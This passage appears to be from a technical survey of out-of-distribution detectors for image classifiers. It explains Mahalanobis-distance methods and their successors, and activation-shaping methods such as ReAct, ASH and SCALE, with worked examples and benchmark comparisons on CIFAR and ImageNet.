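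Järve and colleagues, who used OpenOOD's own ResNet-18 networks, also got uneven results. On CIFAR-10, their better likelihood score reached 92.54% on the far-OOD sets, within a point of the best baseline. On ImageNet-200 it reached 71.05%, while ASH, a post-hoc method that prunes and rescales features, reached 93.90%. They suspect that their diffusion model was too small or needed more training. A single Gaussian fitted to the same ImageNet-200 features did better than the diffusion likelihood, at 77.19%, and took under a minute on a laptop processor.

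## Distances in feature space: the Mahalanobis detector and its successors

The single Gaussian that beat a diffusion model on ImageNet-200 features is a simplified version of a 2018 detector that fits one Gaussian to each class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, reported near-perfect results for that detector, including an AUROC of 99.14% for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. It did much worse in later tests, and several newer detectors are attempts to repair it or to do without its Gaussians.

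### Distance to the nearest class mean

The detector works on the features of a finished classifier. It averages the features of the training images in each class c to get a class mean μ_c. It then subtracts the class mean from each training image's features and computes one covariance matrix Σ from all these differences together. The suspicion score of an input with features z is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

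M(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The factor Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the normal variation within a class in that direction. All classes share one Σ because estimating a separate matrix for each class would take far more data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and the ResNet-34 that Lee and colleagues used has 512 features, so a matrix computed from a single class would have no inverse.

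Suppose a network has two features, and images A, at (14, 0), and B, at (10, 3), are both nearest to the class mean for cats, (10, 0). Within a class, the features are uncorrelated, with variance 16 for the first and 1 for the second. A is 4 units from the mean and B is 3, so A is more suspicious by Euclidean distance. The squared Mahalanobis distances are 4²/16 = 1 for A and 3²/1 = 9 for B. B is more suspicious by this measure because cats often lie 4 units from the mean on the first feature but rarely 3 units from it on the second.

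Why should the features be Gaussian at all? Lee and colleagues point out that if every class had Gaussian features with the same covariance, the class probabilities would have exactly the softmax form. They infer that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. The inference runs backwards, because many other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. Expanding the distance shows what is missing:

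zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the class probabilities and training doesn't directly constrain it. But it strongly affects how far an outlier appears to be from the training data. As evidence for their assumption, Lee and colleagues showed that assigning each image to the nearest class mean is about as accurate as the softmax classifier, but this tests only the terms that differ between classes.

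### Layer weights fitted on outliers

The 99.14% came from the distance plus two additions. One shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, much as ODIN does for the softmax score. The other computes a distance M_ℓ at several depths ℓ of the network and adds them up with weights:

S(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x)

Lee and colleagues fitted the weights α_ℓ by logistic regression on a validation set with 1,000 images from each pair of ID and OOD datasets. These images were separate from the test images, but the OOD images in both sets came from the same dataset. So although the classifier was trained without outliers, the detector for house numbers had learned from labeled house numbers which layers help to identify them.

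Without the additions, the last-layer distance reached an AUROC of 93.92% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, compared with 89.88% for MSP and 96.65% for ODIN. Shifting the pixels alone raised it to 98.30%, combining layers alone raised it to 98.37%, and doing both raised it to 99.14%. Doing both also cut the share of house numbers that the detector missed at the usual threshold from 45.49% to 3.58%.

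Lee and colleagues also tried replacing real outliers with adversarial examples, which are in-distribution images with small pixel changes chosen to mislead the classifier. The detector performed almost as well on CIFAR-10, but it lost much of its advantage with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

| Foreign images (AUROC, %; ResNet on CIFAR-100) | MSP | Mahalanobis, tuned on real outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial examples |
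| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | 79.5 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.2 | 98.2 | 87.9 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 75.8 | 98.2 | 82.3 |

The detector still beat MSP on all three sets. The last two sets come from collections whose resized copies OpenOOD later excluded for visible artifacts, so artifacts may account for part of its scores on them.

### The retest on OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues list the 2018 paper among those that used test data to help choose settings. They ran the last-layer distance and the multi-layer version separately, along with three of the successors explained below.

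| Detector (far-OOD AUROC, %) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 90.73 | 77.76 | 90.13 | 85.23 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 89.72 | 69.39 | 74.72 | 74.25 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 73.90 | 66.00 | 69.27 | 67.52 |
| Relative Mahalanobis (RMDS) | 92.20 | 82.92 | 88.06 | 86.38 |
| k-nearest neighbours (KNN) | 92.96 | 82.40 | 93.16 | 90.18 |
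| ViM | 93.48 | 81.70 | 91.26 | 92.68 |

On CIFAR-10, the last-layer distance is one point behind MSP, a gap within its variation between training runs. The gap grows to 8 points on CIFAR-100 and 11 on ImageNet-1K, which have more classes. The multi-layer version, which produced the best results in 2018, is worse in every column. Its near-OOD result on CIFAR-100 is 46.31%, which is below chance.

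So part of the original success came from fitting the layer weights to outliers like those in the test set. But that can't explain why the last-layer distance, which has no such weights, performs worse than MSP.

### Relative Mahalanobis: subtracting a background

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found one reason the Mahalanobis detector performs poorly on near-OOD inputs. The squared distance is a sum over directions in feature space, and directions that don't help identify OOD inputs still add noise to it.

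They simulated 1,024 features, each with standard deviation 0.25 within a class. Only the first feature differs between the two classes, with means −1 and +1, and foreign inputs are centered at −3 and +3 on that feature. A detector using only this feature would make almost no errors, since foreign inputs are typically eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. That difference adds 64 to their squared distance. But over all 1,024 features, the squared distances of ID inputs average 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so the distances of ID and foreign inputs overlap considerably. A normal approximation predicts an AUROC of about 83%, and the simulation gave 83.13%.

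A network trained on CIFAR-100 behaved similarly when Ren and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger distances than the CIFAR-100 images along the 120 directions with the most variance, but not along the remaining directions, which still contributed a large part of the total distance.

Their fix fits one more Gaussian to all training features, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the distance to it:

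RMD(x) = min_c [M_c(x) − M₀(x)]

Here M_c is the squared distance to class c and M₀ is the squared distance under the background Gaussian. Along directions that the classes share, the two Gaussians are nearly identical, so their contributions cancel. In the simulation, a foreign input's first feature adds about 65 to M_c but only about 8.5 to M₀, because the background Gaussian is much wider there. Most of this contribution therefore remains after subtracting M₀, and the AUROC rises to 100%. The method has no settings to tune.

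Ren and colleagues made no far-OOD claim for the relative Mahalanobis distance, since they considered the plain distance highly effective there. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 74.91% to 81.01%, just above the 80.14% of MSP. On a benchmark of bacterial DNA, the AUROC rose from 53.10% to 68.98%. The plain distance had reached 66.19% on that benchmark early in training, then got worse as the classifier became more accurate. For a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance was slightly better (94.42% against 93.09%).

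In the OpenOOD table, the correction also improves far-OOD detection, by 13.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 12.1 on ImageNet-1K. This suggests that shared directions caused much of the error in those networks. But the correction carries a risk, because an input far from all the training data also has a large M₀, and subtracting it discards some of the evidence that the input is an outlier.

### KNN and ViM

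KNN, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. It scales every feature vector to length 1, stores the vectors of the training images, and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th closest stored vector. An input near any well-populated region of training features therefore counts as familiar.

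In OpenOOD's retest, KNN beat MSP on the far-OOD sets of all four benchmarks. Its results varied little across three training runs, though that is a small sample for judging the effect of the seed. KNN needs much more memory than the Mahalanobis detector. For ImageNet-1K, it stores 1.2 million vectors of 2,048 numbers, which take up nearly 10 gigabytes at standard precision, while the Mahalanobis detector's class means and covariance matrix take up about 25 megabytes. Zhang and colleagues add that stored features of training images are open to privacy attacks.

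KNN still depends on the information in the features. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies classifiers trained on images from a single domain. If the variation within each class shrinks toward zero, nearly all the remaining feature variance lies in at most C − 1 directions, where C is the number of classes. These directions then dominate Euclidean distances, even if they don't help detect inputs far from the training data.

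ViM, by Wang and colleagues (2022), looks in the other directions. It finds the subspace in which the training features vary most and measures the length of the part of z that lies outside it, the residual r(x). In the cat example, a one-dimensional subspace along the first feature would give image A a residual of 0 and image B a residual of 3. ViM then treats the residual as the logit of an additional, "virtual" class:

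S(x) = exp(a‖r(x)‖) / (exp(a‖r(x)‖) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

In this formula, the zⱼ are the ordinary logits, and the constant a scales the residual to match them. An input looks suspicious if it has a large residual, small logits, or both.

Ren and colleagues, by contrast, found the low-variance directions uninformative, but they were testing near-OOD images. ViM's OpenOOD results fit both findings. On ImageNet-1K, ViM beats MSP by 7 points on the far-OOD sets (92.68% against 85.23%) and loses to it by 4 on the near-OOD sets (72.08% against 76.02%). CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal probably activates the same combinations of features as familiar animals do, while a texture can produce combinations that hardly ever occur in training.

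### Mahalanobis++: removing the length of the feature vector

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, returned to the plain Mahalanobis distance and asked why it works on some ImageNet networks and fails on others of similar accuracy. On NINCO, the FPR95 was 58.2% for a SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% accuracy, but only 31.3% for an older vision transformer (ViT) with 84.5% accuracy.

They compared the lengths of the feature vectors, which in high dimensions should be nearly equal within a Gaussian class. This was roughly true of the ViT, but SwinV2's lengths varied widely, both within and between classes. SwinV2's classes also had quite different variances, so a shared covariance matrix fitted them badly.

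As a result, the detector treated short vectors as familiar whatever the image showed. Müller and Hein multiplied the SwinV2 features of the foreign images by a constant and left the ID features alone. The detector caught every foreign image when the vectors were doubled in length and none when they were halved. It even accepted a vector of zeros. Black and single-colored images tend to produce short vectors, which explains why the detector had missed them even though they are obviously foreign.

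The repair is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distances. In the cat example, suppose cats' feature vectors always point within 12 degrees of the first axis but vary a lot in length, which gives the first feature its large variance. Image C has features (2, 1). Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 8²/16 + 1²/1 = 5. For samples from a two-dimensional Gaussian, this value is below 6 about 95% of the time, so C would pass as a cat. But C points 27 degrees away from the axis. After the division, its second feature is 0.45, whereas no cat's exceeds 0.21, so C stands out. The drawback is that an image with features (1, 0) now looks like an ideal cat, even though it activated the network only weakly.

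Müller and Hein tested detectors on 17 kinds of very simple artificial images, including noise. They counted a detector as failing on a kind if it accepted at least 10% of those images. The plain Mahalanobis distance failed on 5 kinds with a ConvNeXtV2 network, 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP-based transformer. Mahalanobis++ failed on none with any of the three networks.

The table below shows the reported FPR95 on OpenOOD's far sets for ImageNet-1K, where lower is better. The bottom row is calculated from the reported averages over all five test sets and over the two near-OOD sets.

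| Network (far-OOD FPR95, %) | MSP | KNN | ViM | RMDS | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-02-L (transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K) | 19.5 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 10.3 |
| SwinV2-B (transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K) | 35.1 | 20.2 | 17.5 | 20.8 | 22.7 | 13.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional, ImageNet-1K only) | 55.7 | 46.2 | 39.9 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 34.9 |
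| DeiT3-B (transformer, ImageNet-1K only) | 51.6 | 57.2 | 29.6 | 35.6 | 37.9 | 34.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 60.5 | 34.2 | 29.4 | 50.8 | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Average of 44 networks | 44 | 35 | 28 | 30 | 29 | 23 |

Over near and far sets together, Mahalanobis++ improved on the plain distance in 41 of the 44 networks and was the best method in 30. The three exceptions were a ResNet-50 and two ViTs trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularization, whose feature lengths were already well behaved. On ResNet-101 the overall average improved, but far-OOD detection got worse. Discarding the length evidently does some harm in these networks. Subtracting the background is also risky, since on ResNet-101 RMDS accepted nearly twice as many far-OOD images as the plain distance did.

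The ResNet-50 result complicates OpenOOD's finding against the 2018 detector, because it shows that whether the detector works can depend on how the network was trained. Müller and Hein used the same architecture as Zhang and colleagues, but with different weights and a higher accuracy (80.9% against 76.18%). With Müller and Hein's weights, the plain distance wrongly accepted about 32% of the far-OOD images, while MSP accepted about 66%. With the OpenOOD weights, the plain distance scored 11 points of AUROC below MSP.

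Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, similarly found across a large set of pretrained models that performance can shift substantially with the pretraining data and the fine-tuning. They divide each feature vector by its length raised to a power β, where β = 0 gives the plain distance and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. They choose β using only ID data, which typically works better than a fixed value. Another variant, *MahaVar* (2026), uses the variation in an input's distances to the class means.

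### Vendi Novelty Scores

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) bases its detector, VNS, on the Vendi score, a measure of diversity. The Vendi score of a set of n vectors is 1 if they all point the same way and n if they are all perpendicular to each other. VNS adds the normalized features h of a new input to the training features of class c and computes how much the diversity of the class rises. A novel input raises it more than a familiar one does.

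Computing this exactly for every class would be slow, so they keep only the main direction u_c of each class and the share λ_c of the class's features that it accounts for. For a class with many training images, the novelty is then approximately proportional to

2 − 2(u_c · h)² / λ_c

If λ_c is 0.8, an input with a squared cosine of 0.8 to the main direction has a novelty of 0, and one with a squared cosine of 0.2 has a novelty of 1.5. In practice, the detector measures the angle between an input and each class, so it differs less from earlier methods than the language of diversity suggests. VNS adds these novelties over the K most probable classes, weighting each by the class's softmax probability raised to a power γ. It can also subtract a background term, as RMDS does. Pasarkar and Dieng choose the settings on images of pure Gaussian noise, so VNS uses no real outliers at any stage.

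The paper's main claim is that VNS lowers the average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K to 38.99%, from 45.10% for the next-best method, RMDS++ (the relative distance on normalized features). This is a 13% relative reduction, averaged over three networks and all five test sets. Averaging only the far-OOD sets gives a more mixed result.

| Far-OOD AUROC, % | VNS | RMDS++ | MSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.11 | 92.28 | 90.73 |
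| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 82.67 | 82.22 | 77.76 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 96.07 | 90.39 | 85.23 |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 92.73 | 92.77 | 86.04 |

VNS is far ahead of RMDS++ on ResNet-50, level with it on the ViT, and within about 0.2 points of it on the third ImageNet network, a Swin transformer. On CIFAR-100, KPCA, which measures how badly a compressed description of the training features fits an input, beat both with 84.06%.

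Much of the gain on ResNet-50 seems to come from the softmax weights. When Pasarkar and Dieng replaced the weighted sum with the lowest novelty over all classes, the average AUROC over near and far sets fell from 89.26% to 84.98%, slightly below RMDS++ at 85.27%. Adding the same kind of weighting to RMDS++ raised its average to 88.10%. They also did not compare against ViM or the non-relative Mahalanobis++, although Mahalanobis++ had clearly outperformed RMDS++ on far-OOD images in Müller and Hein's tests.

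VNS's practical advantages are easier to accept. It took 0.78 milliseconds per image on ResNet-50, including the time to run the network, while RMDS++ took 64.66. VNS also did just as well with only 1% of the training images, so it avoids KNN's main drawback.

### Where distances lead

In OpenOOD's published comparison, ViM, KNN and RMDS are the top three post-hoc methods for far-OOD detection on the small CIFAR networks, in a different order on each dataset. VNS has since outperformed all three on CIFAR-10.

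On ImageNet-1K, distance-based detectors do best on transformers and newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt. Mahalanobis++ is the safest choice there, although ViM does better on several DeiT and EVA networks. Much of this performance comes from pretraining. With ConvNeXt-B, Mahalanobis++ accepted 12.8% of far-OOD images when the network had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K and 34.9% when it had not. But it had the lowest FPR95 of the 16 detectors tested in both cases, so its lead does not depend on any overlap between ImageNet-21K and the test sets.

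The main exception is the ResNet-50 that most ImageNet papers use, where VNS reaches 96.07%. In the same experiments, two methods that rescale the network's activations do slightly better, with 96.53% for SCALE and 97.27% for its successor AdaScale. On the ViT, SCALE drops to 75.04%.

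## Clipping and scaling activations: ReAct, ASH and SCALE on ImageNet

SCALE and AdaSCALE, which beat every distance-based detector on ResNet-50 in Pasarkar and Dieng's experiments, are activation-shaping methods. They edit an image's feature vector, whose entries are called activations, just before the output layer. They then compute the logits from the edited vector and take the energy score of those logits. ResNet-50's last hidden layer ends in a ReLU, so none of the vector's 2,048 activations is negative, and ASH and SCALE rely on this.

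### Three ways to edit the activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found that foreign images push some activations of an ImageNet ResNet-50 far above their usual level. These spikes can produce large logits, which make the image look familiar to the energy score. ReAct therefore caps every activation at a constant c:

a′ⱼ = min(aⱼ, c)

ReAct's clipping constant is the 90th percentile of the activations on ID data, which is 1.0 for this network. Sun and colleagues chose that percentile from seven candidates by testing on images of Gaussian noise, so ReAct needs no real outliers at any stage.

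ASH, by Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, removes the small activations instead. It finds the p-th percentile of the image's own activations and sets everything below it to zero. At p = 90, only about 205 of the 2,048 activations survive. The simplest variant, ASH-P, stops there. ASH-B gives all survivors the same value, which is the original total divided by the number of survivors. ASH-S multiplies each survivor by exp(r), where

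r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the surviving activations)

Without negative activations, r is at least 1, and it is large when the small activations made up much of the total.

*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCALE, which uses the scaling factor from ASH-S without pruning. SCALE computes r as ASH-S does, with p = 85 on ImageNet, then multiplies all the activations by exp(r), including the small ones.

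### Two vectors worked through

Suppose a network has six activations and two classes, cat and dog. The cat logit is the sum of the activations, and the dog logit is always 0. ReAct caps each activation at 1.0, and the percentile for ASH and SCALE is set so that two activations lie above it. A photograph of a cat produces fairly even activations, while a photograph of fabric produces one spike.

| Method | Cat: activations | Cat: energy | Fabric: activations | Fabric: energy |
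| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | −4.02 | 2.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | −4.02 |
| ReAct | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | −4.02 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | −2.31 |
| ASH-P | 1.0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2.04 | 2.8, 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −3.43 |
| ASH-S | 8.21, 7.39, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −15.60 | 9.08, 1.95, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −11.03 |
| SCALE | 8.21, 7.39, 6.57, 4.93, 3.28, 2.46 | −32.84 | 9.08, 1.95, 0.97, 0.65, 0.32, 0 | −12.97 |

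Both vectors add up to 4.0, so they get the same plain energy score. ReAct clips only the spike, which raises the fabric image's energy and makes it more likely to be flagged as an outlier.

For the cat, r is 4.0/1.9 = 2.11 and exp(r) is 8.21. For the fabric, r is 4.0/3.4 = 1.18 and exp(r) is 3.24. ASH-S and SCALE therefore enlarge the cat's activations much more. Pruning has the opposite effect, since it removes 2.1 from the cat's total and only 0.6 from the fabric's. With ASH-P, which prunes without scaling, the fabric looks more familiar than the cat.

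ASH-B would turn each vector into two activations of 2.0 and leave their energies equal at −4.02. ASH-B can separate images only when the output layer gives different weights to different activations, as it does in real networks.

### The results on ResNet-50

Results on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark have risen steadily:

| Method (AUROC, %; ResNet-50) | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
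| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH, OpenOOD's result | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| ASH-S | 79.63 | 96.47 |
| SCALE | 81.36 | 96.53 |
| SCALE after ISH training | 84.01 | 96.79 |

About half of ReAct's lead over MSP comes from the energy score, which it builds on. OpenOOD's ASH result seems to be for ASH-B, because Guglielmo and Masana tested all three variants in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), and their ASH-B averages nearly match OpenOOD's. If so, SCALE's real predecessor is ASH-S, and SCALE improves on it by 1.73 points on the near-OOD sets but only 0.06 points on the far-OOD sets. (Xu and colleagues' text gives 0.26 for the far-OOD gain, but their table gives 0.06.)

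In terms of missed outliers, the progress since MSP is large: the far-OOD FPR95 is 51.47% for MSP and 16.53% for SCALE.

Xu and colleagues also stress that SCALE leaves the classifier's accuracy at 76.18%, while ASH-S lowers it to 75.51% and ReAct to 75.58%. This is more a convenience than a real advantage because, as Sun and colleagues point out for ReAct, a system can use the edited activations for detection and the original ones to classify the inputs it accepts.

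ISH (intermediate tensor shaping) applies the same idea during training. It fine-tunes the trained network for ten more passes through the ID data. The network computes predictions as usual, but when ISH updates the output layer's weights, it multiplies each image's activations by that image's exp(r). Images with a high r, which Xu and colleagues regard as the most typical ID examples, therefore have more influence on the update. ISH uses no outliers of any kind. Ten extra passes without this weighting gave 82.67% on the near-OOD sets and 96.24% on the far-OOD sets, so about half of ISH's near-OOD gain over SCALE comes from longer training. The far-OOD gain of 0.26 points is hard to interpret because ImageNet-1K results usually rest on a single trained network.

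For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues use 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O as validation outliers. OpenImage-O also supplies one of the far-OOD test sets, which gives tunable methods a small advantage. SCALE doesn't seem to depend on this advantage, since it still reaches 95.02% at p = 70 instead of 85.

The training recipe matters more. When Zhang and colleagues ran ASH on ResNet-50s trained with six kinds of data augmentation, its far-OOD AUROC ranged from 92.17% to 96.05%. Other researchers have since made similar comparisons across 56 differently trained ResNet-50s.

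### AdaSCALE and other successors

SCALE uses the same percentile for every image. Regmi (2025), in *AdaSCALE*, lets it depend on how stable the image's strongest activations are. AdaSCALE first changes the 5% of pixel values that have the least influence on the predicted class, then measures how much the top 1% of activations shift. They shift more for foreign images. It multiplies the shift by 10 and adds the sum of the top 5% of activations in the altered image, which tends to be higher for ID images and keeps the shift from dominating. Finally, it computes F, the share of ID validation images whose result is no higher, and sets

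p = p_min + (1 − F)(p_max − p_min)

With limits of 60 and 85, an image with F = 0.1 gets p = 82.5 and one with F = 0.9 gets p = 62.5. A higher percentile leaves fewer activations in the denominator of r, so the stable image (F = 0.1) gets the stronger scaling.

On ResNet-50, this raised the far-OOD AUROC from 95.39% to 96.14% and cut the FPR95 from 21.44% to 17.84%. Regmi's far-OOD group also includes scenes from Places, which makes these figures lower than OpenOOD's. On the usual three sets, AdaSCALE reached an AUROC of 97.27% in Pasarkar and Dieng's experiments, the highest so far for this network without real outliers in training.

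AdaSCALE has more settings than its predecessors. Regmi chose most of them once, on ResNet-50, with OpenOOD's automatic search, and then tuned p_min and p_max separately for each network. Fixing p_min at 60 and tuning only p_max lowered the average far-OOD AUROC over eight networks from 92.73% to 91.82%, so the gain does not require much tuning. An ID validation set of ten images worked nearly as well as one of 5,000. AdaSCALE takes 2.91 times as long as SCALE, or 1.56 times as long with randomly chosen pixels, which work about as well.

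Other recent methods also build on ReAct and SCALE. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) separates out the part of the activations that is decisive for the classification and applies SCALE to it. *Catalyst* (2026), combined with ReAct, was practically level with AdaSCALE in one comparison (an FPR95 of 16.54% against 16.92%) and far ahead on CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet-101 (39.46% against 58.42%).

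### Competing explanations

Sun and colleagues suspect that the spikes come from batch normalization, a step that rescales each activation using the mean and variance recorded on the training data. Those statistics don't fit foreign images. When they recomputed them on a batch of foreign images, the spikes disappeared, and the energy score's AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct. Part of this gain may come from processing the two kinds of images differently, which no real detector could do without already knowing which images are foreign. Batch normalization can't be the only cause, because networks with two other kinds of normalization had similar spikes, and ReAct helped there too.

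To explain ASH and SCALE, Xu and colleagues model the activations before the ReLU as Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If μ/σ is higher for ID images than for foreign ones, there is a range of percentiles at which the strongest activations make up a smaller share of the total for ID images. This makes the factor r larger for ID images, as it was for the cat in the example. Scaling widens the gap between ID and foreign images, while pruning narrows it.

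Their measurements on ImageNet support the assumption about μ/σ, but other results fit the argument less well. Xu and colleagues found that pruning alone steadily lowers the AUROC as more activations are removed. But Djurisic and colleagues found that removing the lowest 60% improved the plain energy score on ResNet-50, reducing the average FPR95 from 58.41% to 50.32%. Guglielmo and Masana also measured a small improvement from pruning alone on that network.

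An experiment by Djurisic and colleagues suggests that r does not fully explain why ASH works. They removed the lowest 65% of activations and replaced the rest with random numbers between 0 and 10. The average AUROC was still 90.80%, compared with 86.17% for the unedited energy score. The random numbers erased all information about how large the surviving activations were, so the detector must have relied on which ones survived. Djurisic and colleagues conjecture that large networks produce redundant features and that ASH removes this redundancy.

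ASH-B combines mild scaling with a flattening of spikes, since it sets each surviving activation to r times the survivors' average. At p = 90, scaling the survivors by r without flattening gave an average FPR95 of 36.72%, and ASH-B gave 27.58%. Scaling by exp(r) gave 22.80%. Both flattening and stronger scaling therefore seem to help on ResNet-50.

Guglielmo and Masana tested the assumption about μ/σ on all four OpenOOD benchmarks and found that it held on only one. In their results, SCALE still beat the plain energy score on three of the four, including at least two where the assumption fails. The argument is therefore at best a partial explanation of why SCALE works.

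### The reversal on CIFAR-10

With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ASH has a far-OOD AUROC of 78.49% in OpenOOD's comparison, while MSP has 90.73%. The standard deviations over three training runs are 2.58 and 0.43 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. ReAct, at 90.42%, is about level with MSP. On CIFAR-100, where the images are the same size, ASH beats MSP by almost three points, so small images alone don't explain its poor result on CIFAR-10.

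Guglielmo and Masana sorted each image's activations by size and compared the average profiles. On ImageNet, foreign images have stronger top activations and weaker low ones than ID images, like the fabric in the example. On CIFAR-10 the pattern is reversed. If the foreign image in the example had the even vector and the ID image had the spiked one, SCALE would put them in the wrong order, with an energy of −32.84 for the foreign image and −12.97 for the ID image.

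SCALE scores lower than plain energy on CIFAR-10, but higher than ASH. Using each method's best settings, Guglielmo and Masana report averages over the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of 90.00% for plain energy, 85.18% for SCALE, 82.90% for ASH-S and 77.50% for ASH-B. MSP averages 89.83% on the same sets, as calculated from OpenOOD's figures.

Yet Djurisic and colleagues reported that ASH-S clearly beat MSP on CIFAR-10, with 96.61% against 92.46%. They used a different network, DenseNet-101, and different test sets. Two of those sets were resized collections, one of which OpenOOD excludes because of its artifacts. Even in their results, ASH-S did worse than plain energy on scenes from Places365 (88.34% against 91.64%).

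Regmi's results on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets, averaged over DenseNet-101 and a wide ResNet, fall between these findings. ASH scored 83.35%, MSP 90.88% and SCALE 91.93%. ASH therefore also fails on networks other than ResNet-18, but whether SCALE fails depends on the network. AdaSCALE scored 92.66% in the same test, slightly better than MSP.

### Transformers and other networks without a final ReLU

Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct, the two best post-hoc methods in their ResNet-50 tests, did much worse on vision transformers. Results also varied between networks in Regmi's tests on ImageNet-1K.

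| Network (far-OOD AUROC, %, Places included) | MSP | Energy | ReAct | ASH | SCALE | OptFS | AdaSCALE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 84.06 | 88.09 | 92.98 | 94.43 | 95.39 | 93.87 | 96.14 |
| RegNet-Y-16 | 90.08 | 93.82 | 86.17 | 83.94 | 94.16 | 86.73 | 95.84 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 87.92 | 81.13 | 75.33 | 41.57 | 62.58 | 83.62 | 91.48 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 84.62 | 76.34 | 83.65 | 52.16 | 72.32 | 87.35 | 86.83 |
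| Swin-B (transformer) | 82.02 | 63.99 | 84.77 | 43.20 | 66.77 | 87.79 | 87.14 |
| Average of 8 networks | 85.14 | 83.33 | 87.67 | 74.38 | 84.06 | 89.67 | 92.73 |

Averaged over all eight networks, SCALE does worse than MSP, and ASH does much worse. EfficientNetV2-L is a convolutional network, so the cause isn't unique to transformers.

Guglielmo and Masana blame the missing ReLU. Without it, the last hidden layer of a ViT, a ConvNeXt or an EfficientNet can produce negative activations, and then r loses its meaning. If the activations are 3, 1, −1 and −2 and the top two survive, the total is 1 and the survivors add up to 4, so r is 0.25. If the last activation is −4 instead, the top two are unchanged, but the total is −1 and r is −0.25, so SCALE shrinks the vector instead of enlarging it.

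This explains why SCALE loses its advantage, but not why ASH collapses. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests on ViT-B/16, averaged over near and far sets, SCALE's AUROC was only a few points below that of plain energy (68.64% against 72.35%). ASH-P, which doesn't use r, fell to 22.32%, far below chance, so pruning causes most of the drop. This fits the explanation in *CORE* (2026) that ASH assumes only a few activations matter, as in ReLU networks, while the normalization in transformers spreads the information evenly across them. The lowest-ranked activations may also be strongly negative, in which case ASH discards values that are large in magnitude.

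The energy score is a poor starting point for these networks. In Regmi's table, it is 8 points behind MSP on ViT-B/16 and 18 points behind on Swin-B. ReAct improves on energy considerably on both networks, but on ViT-B/16 it only reaches about the level of MSP.

### Repairs for those networks

Some newer shaping methods work on transformers. OptFS (2024) divides the range of activation values into intervals and multiplies the activations in each interval by a separate factor. It beats MSP by almost 3 points on ViT-B/16 and almost 6 on Swin-B, and AdaSCALE with retuned percentiles does about as well. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives a piecewise linear shaping function from theory and reports the best results among comparable shaping methods on a set of networks including two ViTs.

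Guglielmo and Masana's own fix, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), needs no tuning. It sorts the activations of each ID training image by size, then averages across images at each rank to get a reference profile. It replaces each activation in a new image with the reference value of the same rank. Every image then has the same set of activation values, only in different positions. RAS can handle negative values because it never divides by a sum.

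| AUROC, %, near and far sets together | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00 | 89.31 | 82.90 | 85.18 | 90.24 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 84.03 | 87.15 | 89.68 | 90.42 | 86.55 |
| ImageNet-1K, EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76 | 84.27 | 56.18 | 59.05 | 83.78 |
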